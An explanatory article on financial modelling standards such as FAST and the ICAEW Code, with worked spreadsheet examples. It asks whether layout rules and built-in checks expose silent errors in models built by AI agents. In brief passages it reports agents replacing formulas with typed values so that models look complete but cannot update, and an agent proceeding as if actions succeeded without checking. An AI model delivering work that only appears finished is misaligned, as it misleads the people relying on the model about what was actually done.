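# Financial modelling standards and built-in checks as guards against errors by AI agents

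## What is a financial model, and how can it be wrong without anyone noticing?

A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates a company's or project's future finances from stated assumptions. Banks, investors and companies use them to price acquisitions, decide on loans and estimate what a business is worth. Building one is slow work. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had human experts build ten models from scratch, which took an average of 18.3 hours each. The two models that forecast a company's full accounts took 35 hours each.

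Professional financial modellers follow written conventions, such as the FAST Standard, for laying out workbooks and writing formulas. They also build in checks, which are formulas that test whether two figures that must agree do agree. AI agents can now produce a whole model in about an hour, and firms increasingly give them the same kind of written conventions as instructions. Whether this makes the agents' mistakes easier to catch depends on what the mistakes look like, which is easier to see in a model small enough to show in full.

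### Cells, formulas and inputs

A workbook is a spreadsheet file containing one or more sheets. Each sheet is a grid of cells, and each cell's address is its column letter and row number, such as B7. A cell can hold a label, a typed number or a formula. A formula begins with an equals sign and computes its value from other cells, so =B5-B6 subtracts B6 from B5. When someone changes B6, the spreadsheet program recalculates every cell that depends on it, whether directly or through a long chain of other formulas.

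An input, or assumption, is a value that the modeller types into a cell on purpose, such as a tax rate. Everything else in a well-built model should be a formula that leads back to the inputs. These chains of formulas get long. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,001 valuation workbooks by practising analysts, which ran from roughly 2,000 to 35,000 cells.

### A small company in three statements

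Most company models forecast three linked statements. One of these, the balance sheet, lists what a company owns (assets) and owes (liabilities) at one moment. Equity is what would remain for the owners if the company sold its assets and paid off its liabilities. Assets therefore equal liabilities plus equity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) gives this as the formula behind every balance sheet.

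An invented company, with figures in thousands of dollars, opens the year with assets of 350, made up of 100 in cash, 50 in receivables (money customers owe it) and 200 in fixed assets (machines, vehicles and buildings). Its payables (money it owes suppliers) of 30, debt of 120 and equity of 200 also total 350.

The income statement covers a period of time, here Year 1, and works down from revenue to profit. This is how it might sit in column B of a sheet:

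| Cell | Line | Year 1 | What the cell holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Tax rate | 20% | input |
| B2 | Revenue | 500 | input |
| B3 | Operating costs | 380 | input |
| B4 | Depreciation | 40 | input |
| B5 | Operating profit | 80 | =B2-B3-B4 |
| B6 | Interest | 10 | input |
| B7 | Profit before tax | 70 | =B5-B6 |
| B8 | Tax | 14 | =B7*B1 |
| B9 | Profit | 56 | =B7-B8 |

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over the years in which it uses the machine, rather than charging the whole price against the first year's profit. The amount charged each year is called depreciation. It lowers that year's profit, but no cash leaves the company when it is charged.

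Suppose the person who built the sheet had typed 14 into B8 instead of the formula. A typed number where a formula should be is called a hardcoded value. Both versions show 14 on screen, which is correct at today's tax rate. But if the government raises the rate to 25% and the user updates B1, the formula gives 17.5 and the typed number stays at 14. Krumdick and colleagues often found that agents had replaced formulas with hardcoded values, leaving models that looked complete but could not be updated.

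The cash flow statement explains how much cash came in and went out. It starts from profit and corrects for everything that moved profit without moving cash, or cash without profit:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, from B9 | 56 | 56 |
| Add back depreciation, which took no cash | +40 | 96 |
| Receivables rise from 50 to 60 | −10 | 86 |
| Payables rise from 30 to 35 | +5 | 91 |
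| Capital spending on new fixed assets | −60 | 31 |
| Repayment of debt | −20 | 11 |

The rise in receivables reduces cash because the company has counted 10 of sales as revenue that customers have not yet paid for. The rise in payables offsets 5 of that, because the company has counted costs that it has not yet paid. Modellers usually define working capital as receivables plus any stocks of goods, less payables. Here it grows from 20 to 25, which ties up 5 of cash.

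So cash rises by 11, from 100 to 111, in a year when the company earned a profit of 56. Such gaps are ordinary, and they are one reason lenders look at cash as well as profit. Even a profitable company can fail to generate enough cash to pay its bills, according to *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* (2025) by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

With these movements the closing balance sheet follows line by line:

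| | Opening | Movement in Year 1 | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | +11, from the cash flow statement | 111 |
| Receivables | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| Fixed assets | 200 | +60 capital spending, −40 depreciation | 220 |
| Total assets | 350 | +41 | 391 |
| Payables | 30 | +5 | 35 |
| Debt | 120 | −20 repaid | 100 |
| Equity | 200 | +56 profit, no dividends | 256 |
| Liabilities plus equity | 350 | +41 | 391 |

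Both sides reach 391. This is no accident of the numbers chosen, and the reason matters for everything that follows. Written out, the cash flow statement is:

change in cash = profit + depreciation − rise in receivables + rise in payables − capital spending − debt repaid

To get the change in total assets, add the rise in receivables and the change in fixed assets, which is capital spending less depreciation. Receivables, capital spending and depreciation all cancel, and this remains:

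change in total assets = profit + rise in payables − debt repaid

But that is also the change in liabilities plus equity, since profit goes to equity when the company pays no dividends (a dividend would lower cash and equity by the same amount). So if the links are correct, the balance sheet balances whether or not the profit figure in B9 is right, because that figure flows into both cash and equity.

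### Errors that raise no warning

Some spreadsheet mistakes are easy to notice. A formula that refers to a deleted cell shows #REF!, and one that tries to add a number to a word shows #VALUE!. The error usually spreads to every cell that depends on the formula. These mistakes are embarrassing but fairly safe, because nobody would mistake an error code for the value of an acquisition.

A silent error is a mistake that produces a plausible number and no warning. One wrong character is enough to cause one in the example company's model. If B8 reads =B5*B1 instead of =B7*B1, the formula taxes operating profit and ignores the interest, so tax becomes 16 instead of 14. Profit falls to 54, closing cash to 109 and equity to 254, but the two sides of the balance sheet necessarily still match, at 389. The cell holds a live formula that responds properly when someone changes the tax rate. The only trace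 is that tax is 22.9% of profit before tax when the stated rate is 20%, and a reader would have to calculate that percentage to notice.

The error also carries into later years, because closing cash in Year 1 is opening cash in Year 2. If interest stays at 10 and the formula runs across five years, the last balance sheet shows 10 too little cash and still balances.

Real models have many more places where this can happen. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, describe a task in which an agent must forecast a company's three statements for each of 3,653 days and then value the company. If somebody forgets to deduct a $100 expense from cash on one day, cash is wrong on every later day. Some costs in the task average $100 a day over the week but fall only on weekdays, so the model should charge $140 each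 weekday. Charging $100 gives a weekly cost of $500 instead of $700. The agent must also work out what the company is worth on 20 July 2027, whereas Excel's built-in function for discounting future cash (marking it down to its worth at an earlier date) values it at the end of 2026. An agent that forgets to move the result forward by 201 days still gets a plausible company value.

Such errors predate AI. In 2008, according to Poeltl and colleagues, an unclear spreadsheet and a junior associate's mistake led Barclays to buy 179 Lehman Brothers assets by accident.

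Some questionable numbers in a model, though, are matters of judgment rather than errors. Lu and colleagues took companies that two or three professionals had modelled independently and graded each model against another of the same company, on quantities such as forecast revenue and the discount rate. The median model matched its counterpart on only a third of the quantities. In the 14 comparisons of share price where both models used the same year's accounts, no two prices were within 10% of each other. Competent analysts disagree about how fast a company will grow, and no formula settles it, but they agree that the balance sheet should balance and, in the example company, on whether interest comes off before tax. Lu and colleagues likewise distinguish what a program can verify mechanically from what rests on financial judgment. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp (a growth rate of 400%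 is formally a judgment), but it separates the complaint that a model contains a mistake from the complaint that its builder was too optimistic, which people often confuse.

### What an agent is, and how it builds a workbook

A language model by itself takes in text, puts out text and stops. To build a workbook, it needs software around it, called the harness, which gives it instructions and tools. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reports the community's shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. The AI model outputs a request, such as writing a formula into a cell, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the AI model makes no more requests or the harness reaches a limit.

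Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs this cycle. Poeltl and colleagues use it for everything around the AI model that a customer would receive as one product, including default settings. The wider sense is the useful one here because the same AI model in a coding tool and in an Excel sidebar then counts as two different agents, which may produce rather different workbooks.

Agents in the benchmarks most often build a model by writing a program, usually in Python, that puts labels, inputs and formulas into a file. Lu and colleagues gave their agents only a Python interpreter and the ability to write files, with at most 50 turns and 30 minutes per model. Errors can go unnoticed this way because the agent doesn't automatically see the results of its formulas. A person who types a formula into Excel sees the result at once, but the usual Python libraries store the formula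 as text without computing it. To see a number, the agent must have another program, such as the free spreadsheet package LibreOffice, recalculate the file, and then read the result back. A loop that writes one formula across ten years will also repeat any wrong reference consistently across all ten.

Other agents work through an add-in, a panel inside the spreadsheet program. The agent reads the open workbook and edits its cells in place, whether or not the user is watching. OpenAI made its version generally available on all plans on 5 May 2026, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* says that its add-in highlights every cell it changes and warns before overwriting data. The same page advises against using it for audit-critical calculations without verification, or for final client work without human review.

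An agent can also operate a screen as a person would. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes how the harness sends the AI model a screenshot, the model responds with a mouse click or keystrokes, and the harness performs them and takes a new screenshot to show the result. In principle, this lets an agent use any spreadsheet program, including its menus. The guide warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded without checking.

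Agents seem to use the screen more for looking than for building. Krumdick and colleagues gave their agents both screen control and a command line, and the agents typically wrote the first version of the financial model in a single block of Python, hundreds of lines long. GPT-5.4 used the screen mainly to find information, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 used it to inspect the finished spreadsheet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not use it at all. Those were the AI models of early 2026, and these ways of working have since begun to merge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* describes how its coding agent, Codex, can edit an open workbook through the add-in, run code alongside it and, where available, use screen control to start Excel.

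OpenAI also tells users to review formulas, calculations and changed cells before relying on them. That is hard to do for a workbook of 20,000 cells that somebody else built in under an hour, which is the main reason its layout and built-in checks matter. Does making an agent follow professional conventions prevent silent errors, expose them, or only make the workbook neater while the errors remain?

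Cell B8 is a fair test of what modelling conventions do. If they prevent errors, an agent that follows them is less likely to point the tax formula at the wrong row. If they expose errors, the agent may still use the wrong row, but the layout or a check helps a reviewer notice the resulting 16 before anyone relies on it. If they only tidy the model, the 16 appears in a correctly coloured cell under a clear label, the balance check shows "OK", and closing cash is still 109.

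## Which modelling standards exist, and where do they disagree?

Most of the written standards began as one firm's way of working. Grossman and Özlük (2010), in *Spreadsheets Grow Up*, compared three that specialist modelling firms had developed independently: FAST, the Operis method and the Best Practice Spreadsheet Modelling Standards, or BPM for short. Each firm had used its method on its own projects for several years and sold training in it. All three methods are for large financial planning models, rather than for spreadsheets in general or even for every finance spreadsheet. (Grossman and Özlük thought them unsuitable for choosing an investment portfolio, for instance.)

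### Who writes them

BPM first appeared in July 2003. Its publisher, the Spreadsheet Standards Review Board, describes itself as an independent body of experts, but Grossman and Özlük treated it as a subsidiary of BPM Analytical, the company that set it up. They could find no list of members, and the board shared the company's address and phone number. Operis, a British firm that reported training over 1,000 analysts a year, taught a method that Jonathan Swan set out in a 2008 book.

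Less is on record about SMART. Better Solutions' *Financial Modelling*, a reference page, dates it to 2005 and connects it with the modelling firm Corality and the accountants Mazars. The same page gives 2002 for BPM and 2011 for FAST. These dates don't match those of the standards documents, and probably refer to the founding of an organisation in each case.

FAST stands for flexible, appropriate, structured and transparent. An alliance led by people from the firms F1F9 and Financial Mechanics published the first version in March 2010. A separate company, FAST Standard Organisation Ltd, has existed since 28 April 2011, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for FAST STANDARD ORGANISATION LTD (07617819)*. It has no share capital, and the British company register still listed it as active in 2024.

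The current text appears to be version 02c, which the organisation issued in July 2019 as *The FAST Standard* (2019). It promises a new version every three months, or whenever several new rules have accumulated, but none seems to have appeared in the seven years since. The sections on macros and data validation and the appendix on formatting are unfinished, and contain only a note that the organisation is still working out a consensus. Anyone may copy and adapt the text if they credit the source, so FAST is easy to paste into an agent's instructions.

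The other main publisher is ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, which set out to find what the rival methods had in common. It first published twenty short principles for spreadsheets of any kind in 2013, according to *Updated* (2024), its May 2024 announcement of the fourth edition. The Financial Modelling Code followed on 12 November 2018. Lyford-Smith and Hynd (2019), in *Improving your model building practice*, a webinar introducing the Code, said ICAEW produced it partly because modellers don't agree on methodology and buyers of models don't know how to get a consistent product.

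ICAEW compared seven methodologies and consulted more than a dozen organisations to write the Code. Its *Improve your financial modelling practice* (2018) lists supporters including Operis, Mazars and Modano (a firm associated with BPM), but no FAST body. ICAEW reissued the text in August 2024 as the *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), with updated references to the principles but largely the same recommendations as in 2018.

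Many banks and consulting firms also have their own written standards, which most outsiders never see. One consulting firm showed Grossman and Özlük a set of practices detailed enough to count as a full methodology, on condition that they did not disclose the practices or name the firm.

All of these documents are voluntary unless an employer or client makes them a condition of the work. When Grossman and Özlük compared the three methods, nobody had rigorously and independently tested their effect on accuracy.

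### What they agree on

The methods overlap a good deal. The main recommendations in ICAEW's Code would surprise few experienced modellers:

- Keep inputs, calculations and results apart, on separate sheets or in clearly marked sections.
- Type each input in one place only, do each calculation once, and refer back to it wherever the figure is needed again.
- Run time from left to right, and give each period the same column on every sheet that shares the timeline.
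- Use the same formula in every period of a row.
- Break complicated calculations into steps.
- Label every row and give its units.
- Don't bury a value that could change, such as a tax rate, inside a formula.
- Don't hide intermediate calculations.
- Build in checks, and show on every sheet whether any of them has failed.

Two cells can hold "the same formula" with different references, because a spreadsheet program shifts references when someone copies a formula. In the example company's sheet, tax in B8 is =B7*B1. Copied one column to the right for Year 2, it becomes =C7*C1, and since C1 is empty, Year 2 tax is zero. Dollar signs fix a reference, so =B7*$B$1 becomes =C7*$B$1 and still uses the tax rate in B1. Modellers call this anchoring. The FAST Standard Organisation describes consistency along the row as one of only a few universally accepted principles of good modelling.

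Much of this agreement is older than the Code. Eight years earlier, Grossman and Özlük found that FAST, Operis and BPM agreed on entering data once, keeping constants out of formulas, avoiding circular references, copying one formula across the row and building in modules. In *Financial modelling*, a guideline that ICAEW published, Alistair Hynd (2016) of the accounting firm RSM wrote that practitioners were increasingly converging on best practice, but that there would always be exceptions, some of them valid.

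### How binding the rules are

FAST and the Code differ more in how prescriptive they are than in what they recommend. The FAST Standard Organisation holds that nearly all design decisions in modelling are objectively good or bad rather than matters of taste, so it issues numbered rules, mostly worded as "do not", "always" or "never". ICAEW bases the Code on the opposite premise, that no one way of building a model is right for every situation.

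ICAEW therefore warns that the Code is "not intended to be a tick-box compliance tool". It offers the Code as a framework for organisations that want to set their own standard. Under most headings it lists several acceptable techniques, and it cautions that these may not be compatible with one another. For example, a model can't follow two sign conventions at once. ICAEW also points out that taking a good recommendation to the extreme can make a model worse.

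Despite the firm wording of its standard, the FAST Standard Organisation says that "Rules are meant to be broken", provided that the modeller does so consciously and can justify it. The standard qualifies several of its own rules. "Do not use Excel Names" has six listed exceptions. The heading of another rule forbids Excel's NPV function (which discounts a series of future cash flows) in all circumstances, but the explanation underneath proposes using it as little as possible, or very intelligently. An agent given only the headings would therefore be working to a different standard from one given the explanations too, and a firm short of space in its instructions may well paste in the headings alone.

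The FAST organisation states that its remit is spreadsheet design and excludes back-up, version control and testing, although it encourages modellers to think about them. The standard does call for error checks displayed at the top of each sheet. But a workbook can follow every FAST rule without anyone having tested it, and an agent given only FAST has no instruction to test anything.

The Code covers testing. ICAEW recommends predicting how the results should respond to a change in the inputs, then making the change and comparing. In the example company, raising the tax rate to 25% would expose two errors. The typed 14 would not change, and the formula that taxes operating profit would give 20 instead of 17.5.

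### Where they conflict

**Signs.** The FAST Standard Organisation wants nearly all figures on calculation sheets to be positive, so operating costs of 380 are entered as 380, and the label "costs" shows that the money goes out. On presentation sheets, such as the financial statements, outflows are negative because users expect that. A formula that flips a sign should explicitly multiply by −1 instead of using a small minus sign in front of a reference.

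The main alternative is to make costs negative on every sheet, so that profit is a simple sum and nobody has to remember which rows to subtract. ICAEW gives both conventions as acceptable examples. However, it also recommends using the same convention in every part of the model, which is hard to reconcile with FAST's change of convention between sheets.

Either convention works if it is used consistently. In the example company, the formula for profit before tax is =B5-B6, which is 80 minus interest of 10. If another person or an agent later enters the interest as −10, thinking that costs should be negative, the formula gives 90 instead of 70, and the balance sheet still balances.

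**Named cells.** Excel lets a modeller name a cell or range, so a tax formula can read =ProfitBeforeTax*TaxRate. Operis systematically named whole rows. In Excel as Grossman and Özlük described it in 2010, if cells G8 to K8 were named "Cost", typing =Cost anywhere in column H returned the value in H8, even from another sheet. The formula was identical in every column and seemed to rule out picking up the wrong period from another sheet, but every sheet had to have exactly the same column layout. BPM also relies heavily on names.

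The FAST Standard Organisation objects that a formula full of names does not show which cells it uses. The reader has to look up each name, and a name can become out of date when its row changes. It proposes instead repeating the ingredients of each calculation in the rows directly above it, with labels that update automatically. The tax calculation would then have profit before tax on one line, the tax rate on another and tax underneath. This takes many more rows, but the person checking the calculation can see all of it at once. ICAEW says that either approach can be effective.

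**Circular formulas.** A formula is circular when it depends on its own result, and interest is a common cause. Suppose a company has debt of 120 and cash of 50 before interest, and uses whatever cash is left after interest to repay debt. The bank charges 10% on the average balance over the year. Interest then depends on the average balance, which depends on the repayment, which depends on interest. Excel can solve this by recalculating repeatedly. Starting from zero, it calculates interest of 9.5, then 9.975, and settles at 10.

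The standards all oppose leaving a circular reference in a finished model. An accidental one usually comes from a formula error, and Excel normally warns about it, but ICAEW points out that allowing deliberate circular references turns those warnings off. The FAST Standard Organisation adds that modellers who use circularity end up "blinded by precision over the principle of accuracy".

What should replace the loop is less settled, and ICAEW lists several options. One is algebra. Closing debt is 120 − (50 − interest), or 70 + interest, which gives:

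interest = 10% × (120 + 70 + interest) ÷ 2 = 9.5 + 0.05 × interest

So 0.95 × interest = 9.5, and interest is exactly 10. A second option is to simplify the calculation, for example by charging interest on the opening balance, which makes the interest 12. A third is a macro that pastes in trial values until the pasted and calculated values match, with a notice that the figures may be out of date. Two modellers could both follow the rule against circularity and still report different interest for the same loan.

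FAST and BPM give blue text contradictory meanings. The FAST Standard Organisation uses blue for figures that a sheet imports from elsewhere in the model and red for figures that it exports. Grossman and Özlük report that BPM recommends blue for constants. A blue number is a link under one standard and a typed value under the other, so a reviewer who assumed the wrong standard would look for inputs in the wrong cells. ICAEW doesn't think text colour is enough to mark inputs, and wants a coloured background or a border.

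None of the three claims that its colours are better in themselves. BPM makes it a "standard" that different types of cell must have different colours, but only a "convention" which colours they are. The FAST Standard Organisation attaches no philosophical importance to the choice either. It argues that a shared code saves everyone from having to decode each new model, and that this outweighs any one modeller's taste.

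**Macros.** A macro is a small program stored in the workbook, usually written in VBA, Excel's built-in language. The FAST rule is "Do not overuse macros", with no limit given. ICAEW is more specific. Because most users find macros hard to read, it calls VBA "a weapon of last resort" and recommends ordinary Excel formulas for every calculation that affects results. It accepts macros for repetitive jobs, such as printing or running scenarios, and allows them inside the calculations in exceptional cases, which seem to include breaking a circular loop.

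Several smaller conflicts would also trip up anyone trying to satisfy two standards at once:

| Point | One instruction | A conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Long formulas | FAST: never let a formula run past one line | BPM: put each function on its own line |
| Calculation sheets | Operis: a single one | FAST: several, divided by function |
| Grouping and collapsing rows | FAST: generally avoid | ICAEW: acceptable where it helps readability |
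| First period of a row | FAST: same formula as the rest, except in temporary code | ICAEW: may occasionally differ, if clearly marked |

### What "follow best practice" leaves open

An agent or a person told to "follow best practice" could enter operating costs as 380 or −380, name every row or none, and charge interest of 10 or 12, citing a published standard for each choice. A modelling firm whose comments appear in ICAEW's *20 principles for good spreadsheet practice* complained that public bodies inviting bids ask for models that meet "undefined notions" of best practice. It thought that requiring bidders to comply with ICAEW's principles would be much more useful.

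That would help, but it would leave most of these conflicts unresolved. The second principle in ICAEW's *20 Principles for Good Spreadsheet Practice* is to adopt a consistent methodology within the organisation, and it does not specify which. Naming FAST settles more, including signs and named cells. It still leaves macros vague, has no finished guide to formatting and permits justified exceptions that somebody has to judge. The remaining decisions belong in a house standard. For the example company, a few lines would cover the main conflicts:

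- Show costs as positive on calculation sheets and negative on the three statements.
- Do not name cells.
- Calculate interest on the opening debt balance.
- Give input cells a yellow background, and use that background for nothing else.
- Do not use macros.

Four of these lines could be reversed without making the model less accurate, as long as everyone who works on it follows the same version. But the line on interest changes a figure from 10 to 12, so whoever will rely on the model should make that choice, knowing how the bank charges interest.

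## How do layout rules make a mistake visible?

When the example company's tax formula pointed at operating profit, it gave 16 instead of 14, and nothing on the sheet looked odd. Two layout rules, typing each input once and calculating each figure once, mostly prevent mistakes. Most of the others expose them: one formula per row, the figures each calculation uses listed above it, balances that roll forward, flags for timing, and stated units and signs. A fair number of rules only make a sheet easier to read.

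The examples below use a wider sheet than before, with labels in column A, constants such as the tax rate in B, units in C, balances from before Year 1 in D, and the years from E onwards. The row numbers are unchanged, with operating profit in row 5, profit before tax in row 7 and tax in row 8. The correct tax formula for Year 1 is =E7*$B1.

### One place for each input and each result

If the tax rate is entered only in cell B1, two parts of the model can't use different rates. *An Investigation of the Incidence and Effect of Spreadsheet Errors* (Blayney, 2008) describes a developer who types 0.075 into formulas because the rate of VAT, a sales tax, is 7.5% and seems unlikely to change. When the rate changes, somebody may update only some of those formulas.

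Blayney gave accounting students assignments that a program marked by running their formulas on a different set of data. Students complained when it rejected formulas that gave the right answer on the data they had. The program was right to reject them, since a formula that works for only one set of inputs is little better than a typed number.

Keeping inputs apart from calculations also exposes some mistakes, because a typed number among the calculations is then out of place and software can search for it. Blayney's tool flags numbers typed straight into cells and any formula in which a digit directly follows an operator such as * or +. As he describes it, the tool would catch E7*0.2 but miss =PRODUCT(E7,0.2), where the rate follows a comma. This kind of search also can't identify which constants are harmless. For example, ICAEW accepts a 24 in a formula that converts days to hours, but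 not a 24 that adds to a staff count.

Numbers typed directly into formulas are a common mistake. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports an audit of 50 spreadsheets that organisations were already using. These numbers accounted for 182 of the 483 mistakes, more than any other type.

A wrong value in the right cell remains hidden. If the true tax rate is 21% and B1 contains 20%, every formula in the model uses the same wrong rate, so no inconsistency appears. Only a comparison with a source outside the workbook can reveal the error. *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2007) describes how specialist reviewers in London's financial district can check a model's constants against the original documents.

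The same logic applies to calculating each figure only once. Suppose the tax working calculates its own profit, as revenue less costs less depreciation, instead of linking to row 7. The model then contains two versions of profit, one of which leaves out interest, and a later change to one may not reach the other.

If a value is calculated in only one row and that row is wrong, every figure that uses it is wrong in the same way, and there is no second result to compare it with. Built-in checks depend on reaching the same figure by a separate route, so a model that contains them has to calculate some things twice on purpose.

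### One formula per row

Suppose a model has 80 rows of calculations over 120 months, or 9,600 formulas. The FAST Standard Organisation's limit for explaining a formula is 24 seconds, and at that pace a reviewer would need 64 hours to read them all. If each row contains one formula copied across, the reviewer can read about 80 formulas in 32 minutes and use software to confirm that the other 9,520 match. FAST expresses this principle as "Make only two columns matter", meaning the column of constants and the first period.

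Software can check whether formulas match because a spreadsheet program can describe a reference by its position relative to the cell that contains it. Year 1 tax is =E7*$B1 and Year 2 tax is =F7*$B1, but in relative notation both are =R[-1]C*R[-7]C2, meaning the cell one row up in the same column, times the cell seven rows up in column 2. The software only has to compare two pieces of text. In Excel, pressing Ctrl and backslash with a row highlighted selects every cell that breaks the pattern, according to *Intro to Financial Modelling*, a series for ICAEW (Hayes, 2020).

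People copy formulas even without a standard, so ordinary workbooks also have fewer distinct formulas to check than formula cells. In *Enron versus EUSES*, Jansen (2015) used relative notation to count the distinct formulas in spreadsheets from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008) grouped identical formulas in three large accounting workbooks at an international company based in Vienna.

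| Workbooks | Formulas | Distinct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen: median Enron spreadsheet | 128 | 14 |
| Powell and colleagues: median of 50 | 1,294 | 105 or 193, depending on the software |
| Clermont and colleagues: total for three workbooks | 36,429 | 1,859 |

Models for large transactions still take a lot of work to review after this reduction. Croll says they contain from 1,000 to upwards of 10,000 distinct formulas and take from 25 to many hundreds of hours to review. At 24 seconds each, 1,000 formulas would take just under seven hours. Croll's times include more than reading formulas, but they suggest that checking a formula takes much longer than explaining it.

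Row consistency exposes any cell that differs from its neighbours. If somebody types 14 over the tax formula in month 37, comparing that cell with the rest of the row reveals the change at once. Clermont and colleagues describe a clerk who sees a wrong figure, can't easily find the cause, and types the right figure over the formula. The sheet is then correct only until the next update.

The auditor was a computer-science student with little bookkeeping experience. He looked for irregular patterns, then asked the people who had built the workbooks which ones were mistakes. So this kind of review needs fairly little knowledge of accounting, at least until someone has to decide which irregularities are mistakes.

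Powell and colleagues used maps that marked each cell as a label, a number or a formula, and showed which formulas were copies. Their auditors found 44% of the mistakes using the maps. They found another 18% by reading the remaining formulas one at a time, but they did this last, after using the maps and some automated tests to find most of the others. If somebody has typed numbers across a whole row, comparing the cells along the row reveals no odd one out, but a map shows numbers where a reader expects formulas.

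A consistency check doesn't catch a wrong formula that has been copied across a whole row. If the tax row contains the wrong formula =E5*$B1 in the first month and the matching formula in every later month, the software reports that the row is consistent, even though all 120 cells are wrong. In the workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited, each mistake filled about 10 cells on average. Clermont and colleagues found 109 separate mistakes spread over 1,832 cells, or about 17 cells each.

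Copying leaves the reviewer only one formula to find and correct, but Clermont and colleagues warn that correcting a single cell leaves all the other copies wrong. The corrected cell then breaks the pattern, and a hurried reviewer might mistake it for the error and copy the wrong formula back over it.

A formula with a missing dollar sign also passes the test. On the earlier, narrower sheet, the unanchored =B7*B1 is identical in relative notation to its Year 2 copy, =C7*C1, which gave zero tax. The first period shows the correct tax of 14, so a reviewer who looks only at that column would have to spot the missing dollar sign to catch the mistake. The mistake is easier to see along the row, where tax is 14, 0, 0, 0. Software can also search for formulas that refer to blank cells. In Powell and colleagues' audit, 285 of the 316 warnings of this type pointed to real mistakes, although 90% of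 the tool's warnings overall were false alarms.

### Short formulas, with their ingredients above them

Suppose the company pays no tax in a year when it makes a loss. A modeller in a hurry might put the whole Year 1 calculation in one cell:

=IF(E2-E3-E4-E6>0,(E2-E3-E4)*0.2,0)

The cell shows 16. To find the fault, a reader has to look up what rows 2, 3, 4 and 6 contain and then notice that interest, in E6, is in the condition but missing from the amount taxed. Someone skimming the formula to see whether it includes interest would find E6 and move on. The tax rate has no label, and changing B1 doesn't affect it. At 35 characters, the formula isn't especially long; the longest in the median workbook that Powell and colleagues audited had 114.

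Here is the same mistake in a FAST calculation block, with the ingredients listed above the result:

| Row | Label | Constant | Unit | Year 1 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Operating profit | | $000 | 80 | E20: =E$5 |
| 21 | Tax rate | 20% | % of profit | | B21: =B$1 |
| 22 | Tax | | $000 | 16 | E22: =MAX(0,E20)*$B21 |

A reader who knows how company tax works can spot the mistake without decoding a formula, because the first label is "Operating profit" where they expect "Profit before tax".

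This only works because the labels in a FAST block are links too, so A20 contains =A$5. A modeller who links to the wrong row then sees that row's name as well as its number. If somebody types "Profit before tax" into A20 while E20 still links to row 5, the block shows 80 beside a label that hides the mistake, which is arguably worse than the long formula. An agent loses this protection if its Python script writes labels as plain text, even when the result looks exactly like a FAST block.

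Blocks also do little to reveal omissions. If the tax authority limits how much interest a company can deduct and the modeller doesn't know this, the block will lack the limit, but every line in it can still be correctly labelled and linked. Powell and colleagues recorded only 13 omissions among the 483 mistakes they found. Omissions may be rare, or the auditors may have missed some, because they had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets and a missing item is hard to notice without knowing what should be there.

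The FAST Standard Organisation also says a formula should be no longer than the modeller's thumb in Excel's formula bar. ICAEW is less sure about such limits and notes that some calculations are easier to follow when the modeller exceeds them. But its modelling series explains that splitting a calculation over several rows lets a reviewer look at the result of each step instead of taking the formula apart. In the block above, the separate steps show 80, 20% and 16, while the long formula shows only 16.

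Limiting the length of formulas mostly makes them easier to read, while labelling the steps does much more to expose a mistake. The wrong formula =E5*$B1 is seven characters long, and Powell and colleagues found that even simple formulas often referred to blank or wrong cells.

The extra rows in a block are mostly links. Even in the Enron spreadsheets, Jansen found that 35% of formulas only passed on the value of another cell, and FAST adds many more of these. Any of them could point at the wrong row. FAST therefore has every link point directly to the original figure, not to another link, so a reviewer can reach the source in one step.

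### Balances that roll forward

A roll-forward takes the opening balance, adds and subtracts the year's movements and gives the closing balance, which becomes the next year's opening balance. The company's fixed assets would look like this if it spent another 60 in Year 2:

| Row | Fixed assets, $000 | Before Year 1 (D) | Year 1 (E) | Year 2 (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Opening balance | | 200 | 220 |
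| 31 | Capital spending | | 60 | 60 |
| 32 | Less depreciation | | 40 | 40 |
| 33 | Closing balance | 200 | 220 | 240 |

The opening balance in E30 is =D33 and the one in F30 is =E33. Because the starting 200 has its own column, Year 1 can use the same formula as every other year. Without that column, the first opening balance would need a different formula, and Hayes says modellers still disagree about this exception.

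FAST rejects calculating the same closing balances in a single row, as all spending to date minus all depreciation to date. If one of these running sums is wrong in Year 7, the cause may lie in any of the first seven years. A reader can check a roll-forward one column at a time with mental arithmetic.

Suppose the company buys nothing after Year 1, but the model keeps charging depreciation of 40 a year. The closing balance falls from 220 in Year 1 to 20 in Year 6 and −20 in Year 7. The last figure must be wrong, because a company can't own a negative amount of machinery. A running sum would also show the −20, but the roll-forward shows why, with an opening balance of 20 directly above a charge of 40. Croll lists fixed assets that depreciate below zero among the things reviewers usually look for.

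A wrong movement carries forward into the next year's balance without causing a mismatch. If somebody enters the Year 1 spending as 6 instead of 60, Year 1 closes at 166, Year 2 opens at 166 and every column still adds up.

A formula can also link to the wrong balance in the right block, for example when calculating interest on debt. The opening and closing balances are both called debt, and both contain plausible amounts. The FAST Standard Organisation has modellers add "BEG" to the label of every opening balance. If the label is a live link, "BEG" appears wherever the model uses that balance.

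### Flags for timing

A formula that has to be the same in every column must allow for loans starting and ending. Operis describes a tempting shortcut, in which a modeller writes a repayment formula and copies it only across the ten periods in which the borrower repays, leaving the rest of the row empty. Only the modeller who built the resulting model can understand it.

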